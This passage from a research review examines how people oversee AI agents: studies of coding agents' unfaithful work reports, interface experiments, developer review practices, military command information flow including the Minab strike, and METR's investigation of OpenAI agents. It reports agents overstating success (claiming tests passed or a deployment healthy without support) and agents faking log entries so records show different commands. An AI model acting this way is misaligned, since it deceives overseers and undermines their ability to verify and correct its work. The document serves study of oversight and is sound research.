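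Some claims failed the hand check. One report stated that all tests passed when the agent had only searched the test files. Another stated that the agent had created a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes, but the log contained no command to create one.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), one researcher compared 435 reports from the same collection of sessions with their logs, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37 per cent). Yang and colleagues caution that this figure describes their sample and not the whole collection, and an unsupported claim may still be true. But because people made the judgements, the figure is better evidence than the model's 35.3 per cent.

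They also studied 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69 per cent, the agent had overstated its success. In some of these cases, it had also done real work. One agent fixed a program and reported that the live version was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had succeeded on the previous version, and the new one had not started yet.

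Some results are more favourable to the agents. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 combinations of agent and model small coding jobs with a tempting shortcut. In 12 attempts each, most of them never took the shortcut and reported the job as done. The jobs were short and had one-line instructions, so there was less to misreport than in a long session.

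Admissions of failure also seem to be more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. A developer with limited time should therefore probably spend it checking reports of success.

### Linking each claim to a logged action

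Few developers would want to read a list of 59 actions. A short report can still be useful, even if it is incomplete or imperfect, when each claim links to the logged action that supports it. A developer can then check "all tests pass" by clicking on it to see the command and its output, and a missing link is a sign that the claim may be unsupported.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a log can show that an agent retrieved a document without showing which passage supported a claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents an interface that adds such connections. It runs alongside a coding agent and copies the session's messages, commands and results. A second language model then groups these records into steps and draws labelled links between them, for example that an action produced a file, a test checked it, or a result supports a claim. A reviewer can start at the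 agent's conclusion and follow the links back to the original records.

Kim and colleagues distinguish the records, which ordinary software copies, from the links, which are a model's interpretation. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's failed check, a model made a similar judgement and accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder found unsupported. An interface that made the same mistakes would attach links to unsupported claims. A reviewer could discover this by opening the record, but the link might make her feel that she didn't need to.

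Better checking software should help. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the log and looks for the kinds of error they had found. It caught 87 per cent of the claims their annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were correctly flagged. The same model caught 60 per cent when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Because the detector still missed some, they recommend it as an aid to human review.

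Links work best for claims about actions. A link to the edit is enough to support a claim that the agent edited a file. A claim about an outcome, such as a fixed bug, needs a link to a later action that verified it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking outcome claims when the log contains no such action. About a third of the claims in their study were of this kind.

A real check may not support the claim attached to it. The "healthy" report could have linked to a real health check, but a reader would still have had to notice that the check named the older version. Yang and colleagues therefore propose that the agent also state which version each claim concerns, under what conditions it checked the claim, and what remains unchecked. In one of their cases, a plugin started correctly in a test with a simulated client, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it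 hung when the user tried it. The agent should have reported the test result and said that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program.

Logging what an agent did doesn't make its stated reasons faithful, because the log doesn't record why the agent did it. For the ship, a log could show that the system consulted the depth chart before choosing the western channel, which might be enough to make the operator think of the sandbank. But it couldn't show that depth determined the choice. To find that out, someone would have to change the depth on the chart, run the system again and see whether the ship still went west.

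## Can people find an AI agent's errors by reading its plans and action records?

People who use an AI agent check its work by reading the plan and actions shown on screen and deciding whether the result looks right. Few will rerun it with one fact changed to find out why it acted. In the studies so far, people who checked by reading often missed errors. A better layout may help them find errors faster, but there is little evidence yet that it helps them find more.

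### What the screen shows

Magentic-UI is an interface for an agent that can use a web browser, run code and handle files. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes it as open-source software built on Magentic-One, a Microsoft framework for agents.

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy tickets for local museums. The agent first writes a plan, which the user can edit, for example to make the agent use the museums' own websites. While the agent works, the screen lists each action in text, often with the agent's reason for it. The screen also shows the live browser, which the user can take over. The software saves screenshots at intervals and links actions to them. The user can collapse the actions under each step of the plan into a short summary. Before an action that can't be undone, such as a payment, the agent has to ask for approval. When it finishes,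 the agent gives its answer and a summary of how it got there.

Researchers call the record of an agent's steps a trace. A trace may mix logged actions with text the agent wrote about them, and the two can look much the same on screen.

Other products have similar features but differ in how often they interrupt the user. Cline, a coding assistant, has a Plan mode for discussing the approach and an Act mode for writing and running the code. In early 2026, according to Changkun's blog, Claude Code sorted actions into those it could take, those it could not, and those that needed the user's approval. Cline let users choose which kinds of action to approve automatically, and had a "YOLO mode" for people who didn't want to be asked at all. Some users had altered the Claude desktop program to bypass its confirmation requests.

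### Small errors that people missed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the plan, step in or try again. The researchers then checked whether the participant and the agent had together got the right result.

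| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family at an aquarium | 12 | 10 |

Most of the errors were small. On the recipe website, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetiser section, although its heading was visible. It also often could not find the aquarium's price for a child and used an estimate instead. This happened in six attempts. Three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

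The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching then. In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed all three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

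Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed odd. This is a sensible way to save time, but it can miss errors such as an estimated ticket price, because the total still looks normal. Others saw a warning sign but did not act on it, including one who noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

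In all, 16 of 31 attempts went wrong, even though the researchers marked generously. The study had no comparison group using a different screen, so its results don't establish how many errors the trace helped people catch. The aquarium task was also unusually hard, because prices changed daily and participants disagreed about which ones to use. People sometimes changed their minds about what they wanted. For example, one participant saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and thought five was probably enough.

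### Flowchart, citations or checklist

Participants in the first study found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three kinds of summary for the second study. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation view explained the answer in prose, with links to the screenshots it was based on. The specification view was a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be correct, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace remained available with all three.

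Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged three finished answers with each summary. Two of the three were wrong.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

The percentages in the first row correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23, so the gaps are small. Each summary also had its own questions, and the specification view may have had easier ones. Answers with that view took more than two minutes longer than with the others, and the extra checking time might explain some of the difference.

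Participants' written comments about their mistakes are more informative. Six of the twelve accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical", and another that they would have followed a similar process. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price. A flowchart shows that the agent looked up the price, but not whether it read the right line of the table. People who approve of the plan may feel that they have checked the answer.

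Designers therefore face a difficult choice between showing the full trace and summarizing it. The full trace may contain evidence of an error, but people give up reading before they reach it. A summary is short enough to read, but it can omit the detail that went wrong and still give a believable account of how the agent reached its answer.

Leaving the agent's process out of the display doesn't solve the problem either. People using the specification view went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation view. One participant complained that the context was "very torn apart". Participants liked the full Magentic-UI trace least of the four displays on average, but thought it would be best for checking answers.

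One clear advantage of the specification view was that it showed what the agent had not done. A list of actions has no entry for a price the agent never found or an option it never considered. The checklist could show an unmet requirement, and the list of assumptions could show that the agent had picked one of several options. Participants praised this list, and two used it to find errors.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

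For the third study, the researchers put the specification view next to the full trace. Clicking a requirement scrolled the trace to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted the evidence. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant its status was unknown. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the original one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could also use a browser to check for themselves, with a suggested limit of five minutes per answer.

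The researchers reported the differences between the interfaces as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₂ − *M*₁) / *s*

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average times for the old and new interfaces, *s* is the standard deviation, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the old interface and 230 with the new one. The difference of 41 seconds is about two thirds of the standard deviation, which was about 62 seconds. After the correction, *g* is −0.65, a medium effect on the scale used for Cohen's *d*. The minus sign means people took less time with the new interface.

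| | Old interface | New interface | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

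Accuracy rose by two answers, from 35 of 48 judged correctly to 37. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, but accepted all 24 right answers with the new one, compared with 22 before. As in Tatasciore's experiment, a fuller explanation helped people accept good results but not reject bad ones.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old interface, people's confidence averaged 5.05 when they correctly accepted an answer and 3.64 when they wrongly accepted one, so low confidence was a useful sign that an answer needed a second look. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so low confidence no longer helped identify wrong answers.

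These results are tentative because the study had only twelve participants. The intervals give the rough range of true effects compatible with the data. The accuracy interval runs from a medium loss to a large gain, so the study can't show that the new interface makes no difference. The interval for finding errors faster includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. Both are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several answers from one person as if they came from different people. The two interfaces may also have led people to catch different errors, in which case comparing the times means comparing easier errors with harder ones.

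Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers had added the ticks by hand, following the agent's account, so the checklist showed a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched the screenshot, and missed errors elsewhere.

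### How developers review coding agents

People checking an agent in a laboratory know they are supposed to look for errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about what they do at work.

They did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and split large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work, partly because small jobs finished quickly. Some treated an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. One said an agent that had gone off track rarely recovered, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

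Most of the checking came afterwards, and it was hard work. Developers found the agent's code more difficult to read than their own, and there was a lot of it. After each correction they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else. One developer still read and approved every line of serious software. Others used shortcuts:

- They checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. This is risky, since agents often drop planned steps, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found.
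- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This works only as well as the tests do, and the developer has to see the test results rather than the agent's claim about them.
- They glanced over the changes, reasons and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident if they agreed, although agents can share the same mistake.

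Dhanorkar and colleagues think developers need these shortcuts because nobody can read everything an agent produces. That seems fair, but the interviews can't show how many errors developers miss by using them. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most of the jobs they gave to agents were small. Reviewing a full day of an agent's unsupervised work is probably much harder.

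A small observational study suggests that users pay less attention once an agent starts carrying out its plan. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use Cline to write a program that copied data between Excel files. All four engaged actively during planning. Once Cline began generating code and running tools, two looked away from the laptop, and a third made the remark that became the paper's title. When the Excel file looked right, the engineers did not check the code.

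Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the program had, and only two could explain what the first function did. Asking for the number of functions is a rather harsh test, since someone could review a program well without counting them. But only half of the engineers felt confident that the code could handle unusual cases, which can't be judged from a file that looks correct. The one engineer who examined the process more closely did so because he had noticed something wrong in the output.

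### Catching errors in the plan

If people pay most attention to the plan, designers could try to have them prevent errors at that stage, but the evidence that this works is mixed. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied agents that plan first and then act. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' summary, involving users in the planning did not lead to appropriate trust.

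In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites. They compared four strategies that differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's ability to step in and correct a problematic action as much when one did occur.

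These findings are compatible. A plan lets the user rule out a bad approach, such as buying from a reseller, before the agent starts. But it can't cover things the agent only comes across later, such as a missing price or an unexpected tick box. A user who has approved the plan may also be less inclined to question the steps that follow from it, though neither finding establishes that.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues found from participants' comments that people had to be able to intervene and to recognise when their judgement was needed. A stop button is of little use to someone who sees the agent tick a box but doesn't realise that the box changes the price.

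### Approval requests

An approval request marks such a moment by stopping the agent until the user decides. It works only for actions that the software flags as risky. Estimating the price of a ticket does no irreversible harm, so a rule about irreversible actions would not trigger a request. The agent would first ask for approval when it was ready to pay, and the total shown would already include the mistake.

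Asking about every action would cause a different problem. A coding session often involves dozens of actions, and few people would think carefully about the fiftieth request. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired. In that model, too many requests can make the system less safe, and the software has to limit them so that an attacker can't deliberately wear the reviewer down. The result is theoretical, but the users who disabled Claude's confirmations suggest that frequent requests do irritate people. Mirsky and colleagues add that handing a decision to a person achieves nothing if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

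The usual answer is to sort actions by risk, approve the safe ones automatically and ask about the rest. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the checks to the possible harm, with a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval for high-impact actions such as moving money or deleting data. It also recommends that agents prefer actions people can undo, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it, or moving a file to the recycle bin. Preferring reversible actions may be the most dependable of these measures, because the user doesn't have to spot the error before the agent acts.

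The agent's requests for approval could also be more useful. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to suggest alternatives when the agent interrupted them, but could only accept or reject its proposal. A request to pay could list the assumptions behind the total. For example, "Pay $312, assuming that you are not a Washington resident" would let the user correct a wrong assumption about residency.

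### Designs that might help

Linking a short checklist to the full trace is the most direct attempt to deal with the trace's length, but it has had only one small test so far. In that test, people wrote the checklist and highlighted the evidence, which made conditions easier than they would be in practice. A real product would need software to do this, probably another language model, which would make mistakes of its own. But the software could also check each requirement against the website instead of copying the agent's claim, which might make the green ticks more trustworthy.

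Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose showing the plan, the log and the agent's report together. The interface would mark planned steps that have no matching action and actions that were not in the plan. This would help developers who treat the plan as a record of what the agent did, but not when the agent carried out every step and did one of them badly, as happened at the aquarium. The researchers have not tested the interface with readers.

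Catalan and colleagues suggest replacing some of the text with flowcharts, graphs or speech, and making people think before the agent continues. In the Magentic-UI study, people found errors least often with the flowchart. Diagrams may well hold attention better than scrolling text, but designers should test whether they also help people catch more errors. Making people stop to think has the drawbacks already seen with cognitive forcing, and an agent that works for hours would need to pause at the right moments.

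Letting people edit the assumptions seems more promising. Participants in the third study asked for this, and three of them disagreed with assumptions the agent had made. Someone who changed "not a Washington resident" to "resident" could have the agent redo only the steps that depended on that assumption. Similarly, people in the first study had wanted to return to the step that went wrong and continue from there. Editing assumptions would also suit users who work out what they want only after seeing some results.

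People who review large numbers of finished conversations also face boredom. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes three months of changes to an interface that tutors used for this kind of review. A filter that let them choose which conversations to examine made the work more stimulating, and sharing cases with colleagues gave them a sense of community. But they remained unsure whether their interventions made any difference. Changing the layout can't fix that unless the system also shows reviewers the results of their corrections.

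Future tests need to measure more than how people feel about a design. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) separates perceived oversight (how carefully and successfully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they did to look for evidence) and effective oversight (whether they found and dealt with the defect). Its participants wore eye-tracking glasses while reviewing an agent's programming. Some tasks contained an obvious defect, some a silent one and some none. The distinction mattered in the third Magentic-UI study, where confidence rose but the number of errors caught stayed at 13 out of 24. A larger version of that study could plant the same silent errors in both interfaces and limit reviewers to the time they would spend at work, where few people would redo the whole task in a browser.

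## What do commanders and managers above the operator need to see?

People who authorise an AI agent's work rarely read its plan or its trace. A head of engineering may learn only that a developer approved the change, and a general only that a crew approved the strike. A one-word approval is easy to pass upward, but it omits what the operator checked and how much time she had.

Commanders also have a different job from operators, who judge one decision as it happens. Commanders set limits beforehand, divide authority among many systems and people, and answer for the outcome afterwards. Nobody above the Patriot crew could have judged the Tornado's track for them within a minute, but people above them had chosen their training and the rules for firing.

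### One flight seen from two ranks

Suppose an army brigade uses twelve drones to carry blood to aid posts, on about thirty flights a day. Four operators each supervise three drones. A colonel has authorised the drones to choose their own routes, as long as the estimated chance of arrival is at least 90 per cent.

A drone can cross a valley in 12 minutes with a 90 per cent chance of arriving, or follow a ridge in 26 minutes with a 97 per cent chance. It proposes the valley. Both estimates depend on a nine-day-old map of enemy positions. The operator has just heard on the radio that someone is shooting in the valley, so she wants the ridge route. The duty officer, who ranks between her and the colonel, overrules her because a patient is losing blood, and the drone never arrives.

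| | The operator should see | The colonel should see |
|---|---|---|
| Before | the planned flights, the limits on them, and what she may change or stop | how often such flights have succeeded, what a drone does when it can't stay within a limit, and how many flights each operator has to watch |
| During | both routes, their risks, and the age of the map | flights near or outside the limits, faults that affect several drones, and operators with too much to check |
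| After | what happened, and whether her doubt was justified | the record of the flight, including her objection and who overruled it, and which other flights depend on the same map |

The colonel can't follow thirty flights a day in as much detail as the operator does. If he tried, he would be doing her job with less information than she has. But he needs some facts that don't appear in any single flight. A one-in-ten risk of losing the drone may be reasonable for one urgent delivery. If all thirty flights ran that risk, the brigade would lose an average of three drones a day, and at that rate it would have none left after four days.

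The old map also matters more to the commander than to the operator, for whom it casts doubt on only one route. All twelve drones use the same map, so one new enemy gun could bring down several of them on routes that each looked safe enough.

This division of information is a reasoned guess, because very few experiments test what commanders and managers need. In the IMPACT, RoboLeader and Recommender experiments, participants accepted or rejected one recommendation at a time. No participant set limits for a whole fleet, worked from someone else's report of a decision, or was held accountable for the result. A display that helps an operator choose a route may not help a colonel decide whether drones should choose routes at all.

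### What disappears on the way up

After the drone is lost, the reasons for its route might travel upward like this:

| Source | Content |
|---|---|
| Drone's display | Valley: 12 minutes, 90% chance of arrival. Ridge: 26 minutes, 97%. Enemy map nine days old. |
| Operator's note | Drone proposed the valley. Shooting reported there. I wanted the ridge; the duty officer chose the valley. |
| Duty officer's report | Drone took the faster route, within the approved risk. |
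| Colonel's daily summary | One drone lost to enemy fire. No limits breached. |

Every entry is accurate but incomplete. The colonel would probably conclude that nothing needs to change, and the other eleven drones would keep using the map.

The duty officer first replaced the 90 per cent figure with "within the approved risk". Losing such figures does more harm when a decision depends on several facts. If a plan needs three independent facts to be true and each is 90 per cent certain, the chance that all three are true is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. A commander who receives each fact as "confirmed" cannot calculate this.

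The duty officer's report also left out the ridge route and the operator's objection. Without the route, the colonel can't see that waiting 14 minutes longer would have cut the estimated risk from 10 per cent to 3. Such omissions can happen without dishonesty, since a good summary is short, but the duty officer had overruled the operator and had the least reason to mention her objection.

Summaries can also make the evidence look stronger than it was by leaving out the source of each piece. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have changed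 the outcome, though he still wants people to make such decisions.

Such software would need information about how the reports were connected. Three people who observe the same thing separately provide much better evidence than one observer whom two others believe. A commander told only that "three sources agree" can't tell whether they observed it separately.

### Records that keep the reasons

A provenance record stores where each fact came from, when someone last checked it, and who has changed it since. In the brigade, software could use it to put one line at the top of the colonel's summary: "Enemy map nine days old, in use by all twelve drones." LEDGER does something similar for code by linking an agent's claims to its logged actions.

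The colonel could then drill down from the day's flights to a single flight, and then to the operator's note and the original estimates. But "No limits breached" gives him no reason to look further, so the top layer should always show the oldest fact that a decision depended on, the best rejected alternative, and any objection.

A decision log records each choice as people make it. For the lost drone, it would contain both routes, the estimates, the duty officer's decision and the operator's objection, with the time of each. It should also save the screen as it looked when the officer decided. If the software redraws the flight on a map from a week later, which shows the gun, the decision will look reckless. Nobody will be able to see what the drone relied on if the software deletes the old map.

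Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, want commanders to record their own reasoning too. They propose "narrative audits", which turn that reasoning into a record others can hold them to, and command logs that track bias, with a non-digital fallback. They worry that commanders cannot see the political and ethical choices built into the software they use. The colonel's 90 per cent limit is a simple example. Once it becomes a setting, operators may treat it as a fact about safety rather than his judgement about how many drones to risk.

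A commander, like a language model, may write a reason afterwards to fit a choice already made. Writing also takes time, so commanders could write detailed reasons only when setting or changing limits, which they do less often and with less hurry, and let the software log individual flights.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the social scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot or autonomous system carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant information about the system's internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the system caused an accident. Winfield and Jirotka argued that the recorder is essential for establishing responsibility, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without it.

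For the lost drone, the recorder could show which map was loaded, what the cameras picked up and when the motors stopped. It would not contain the radio report or the argument with the duty officer unless someone connected the recorder to the decision log. As with the ship and its depth chart, a recording of a neural network's inputs and outputs doesn't by itself show which input determined the decision.

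### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other death counts go up to 168. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), a wall separated the two by 2016, and the school had its own website.

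The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but an initial internal military investigation found that US forces were probably responsible. In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe the same and concluded that the strike was a war crime (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*).

Most of what is known about the decision comes from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation and spoke to reporters for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Their account concerns the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose and prioritise targets. Maven is not fully autonomous, because people approve the targets it recommends, but commanders who use it depend on the information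 that reaches them much as commanders of an autonomous system would.

According to these officials, the school's site went into Maven with other potential targets, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and came out among the targets recommended for the first day. Staff used to spend hours preparing such lists, but much of that work now took several minutes. The officials said that some staff at US Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

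Published accounts do not establish whether Maven nominated the school. The officials described the system's inputs and outputs but did not say whether software or staff made the recommendation. In an April opinion article, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) cites a former senior defence official who warned against assuming that Maven nominated the school, because the site had probably been on target lists for years. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed people who supplied outdated data.

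Whoever nominated the target, the people who approved the strike did not receive information that should have raised doubt. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Los Angeles Times.

A provenance record on the target might have shown when someone last confirmed the building's use. It could not have shown the analyst's note unless someone had connected the two systems. A commander therefore needs to know which sources the software searched, because "no contradictory information" may mean only that it did not search the source containing the contradiction.

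Most of the staff who might have reviewed the site were gone. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the site, and it is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

Outsiders can't be sure what reason commanders saw for the strike. The officials described an old classification of the site as a military facility, but the UN mission's report describes intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, which the United States failed to verify adequately. Both accounts could be true. The Pentagon's report might settle the question, but officials intended to hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official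 said the investigation was continuing.

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some. A bill introduced in July by members of the House of Representatives would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That would help if the source were independent of the data the AI used. An officer who checked the school by hand against the same outdated database would have found it listed as a military facility.

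### What an approval proves

In September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, testified at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a hearing of the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told the commission, as Military Times reported. She questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. In many cases, she said, the person who makes the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

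If an operator approved 100 of 100 proposed routes, the operator may have examined each one and found it sound, or may have pressed the button without reading. The second is much more likely if the log shows that each approval took two seconds. Commanders could interpret approvals better if they also saw response times, rejections and which evidence the operator opened. But these records don't prove that anyone thought carefully, and operators may open more evidence simply because they know their commander is counting.

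The software's results matter as much as the operator's behaviour. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the commission that the Pentagon should review its operations afterwards to find out whether AI had identified targets correctly. Without the results of these reviews, a commander can't know how much to trust the system. Feldstein also pointed out that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images, which is the kind of check the Minab site needed.

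Collecting those figures takes staff and equipment. A Defense Department inspector general's review in May found that the department had lost or reassigned civilian-harm personnel, ended funding for a platform that managed the data, and let a senior steering committee stop meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to civilian harm. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said it can be difficult to reconstruct how more complex systems produced a particular recommendation.

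Some reasons for a decision never enter the record. The commission opened the hearing with a case from Kirkuk in 2004, when the squad leader Nick Ellison met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A commander who received only the location, the weapon and the shooting would have had good reason to approve an attack. Commanders can allow for such judgements by letting the person closest to the event refuse, even when the information available to commanders supports going ahead.

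### Rebuilding events from agents' records

Investigators and managers who examine an incident afterwards have more time than the operator did, but they depend on what the system recorded. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two employees of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour, and the incident gave them an unusually large set of records. They spent six days on site, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

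The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could work out much of what happened and in what order. To test how complete the records were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the records covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board.

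Which records the researchers received made a large difference. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196 more, including some from the first set, through a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers substantially revised their report after the extra visits. A manager who receives only the records that matched an alarm may have the same problem, because those records can't show what happened where no alarm went off.

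The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate them. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A log designed for investigators would have included the times.

In over 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked entries so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot. They found no agent that had successfully deleted its history, but could not rule it out. Winfield and Jirotka's recorder would therefore have to be out of reach of the system it records, or the system could alter its own record.

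Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had other AI agents do much of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often hard to follow, and made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. Much like a commander, the researchers were relying on summaries they could check only in places.

The agreement with OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions, including which models took part and whether they had hidden their actions. It did not cover how well the safeguards had worked or how training had produced the behaviour, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it. The Decoder reported that METR's own proposal for such investigations is wider and includes whether particular training runs caused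 the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. A manager would need to know both before letting the agents run again.

### Responsibility or borrowed authority

One argument for giving commanders better displays is that they can't properly be held responsible for what they had no way of knowing. The UN mission judged the Minab strike partly by what the United States knew, and concluded that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly. If a target list showed that nobody had checked a building's use for ten years, a commander who approved the strike could not later plead ignorance, and responsibility would belong to someone who had been warned and could have acted on the warning.

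Critics fear that such displays make decisions look authoritative when nobody had time to examine them. According to Military Times, Anthropic's Claude, an AI model inside Maven, ranks targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. A target that comes with a map, a rank and a legal argument looks as though several people have already considered it. Gupta argues that once a system has framed the situation and cut the time available, the last person in the process may approve the action without judging it. In the third Magentic-UI study, people became more confident in wrong answers that came with a tidy checklist of green ticks, which suggests how this could happen.

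The numbers support the critics when the tempo is high. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. A commander who spent five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would need about 83 hours, so no display could have let one person examine them all in a day. Commanders have to delegate most of that work, and well-presented reasons on a screen can hide how little of it their staff have done.

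Commanders can change the tempo of an operation, which operators usually can't. In the Minab case, officials said the demand for an overwhelming first attack had shortened the time for finalising targets. A commander's display should therefore show how many targets nobody has checked against an independent source, and how long the staff would need to check them. If it showed 400 unchecked targets and enough staff to check 50 before the attack, the commander would have to postpone some of the strikes, find more staff, or formally approve strikes on 350 unchecked targets.

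## What do laws and standards require the interface to show?

US military policy has brief rules for interfaces, and they concern the operator's screen. It does not require anyone to show a commander how many targets are unchecked. The European Union has longer rules for civilian AI, but the relevant ones do not apply yet.

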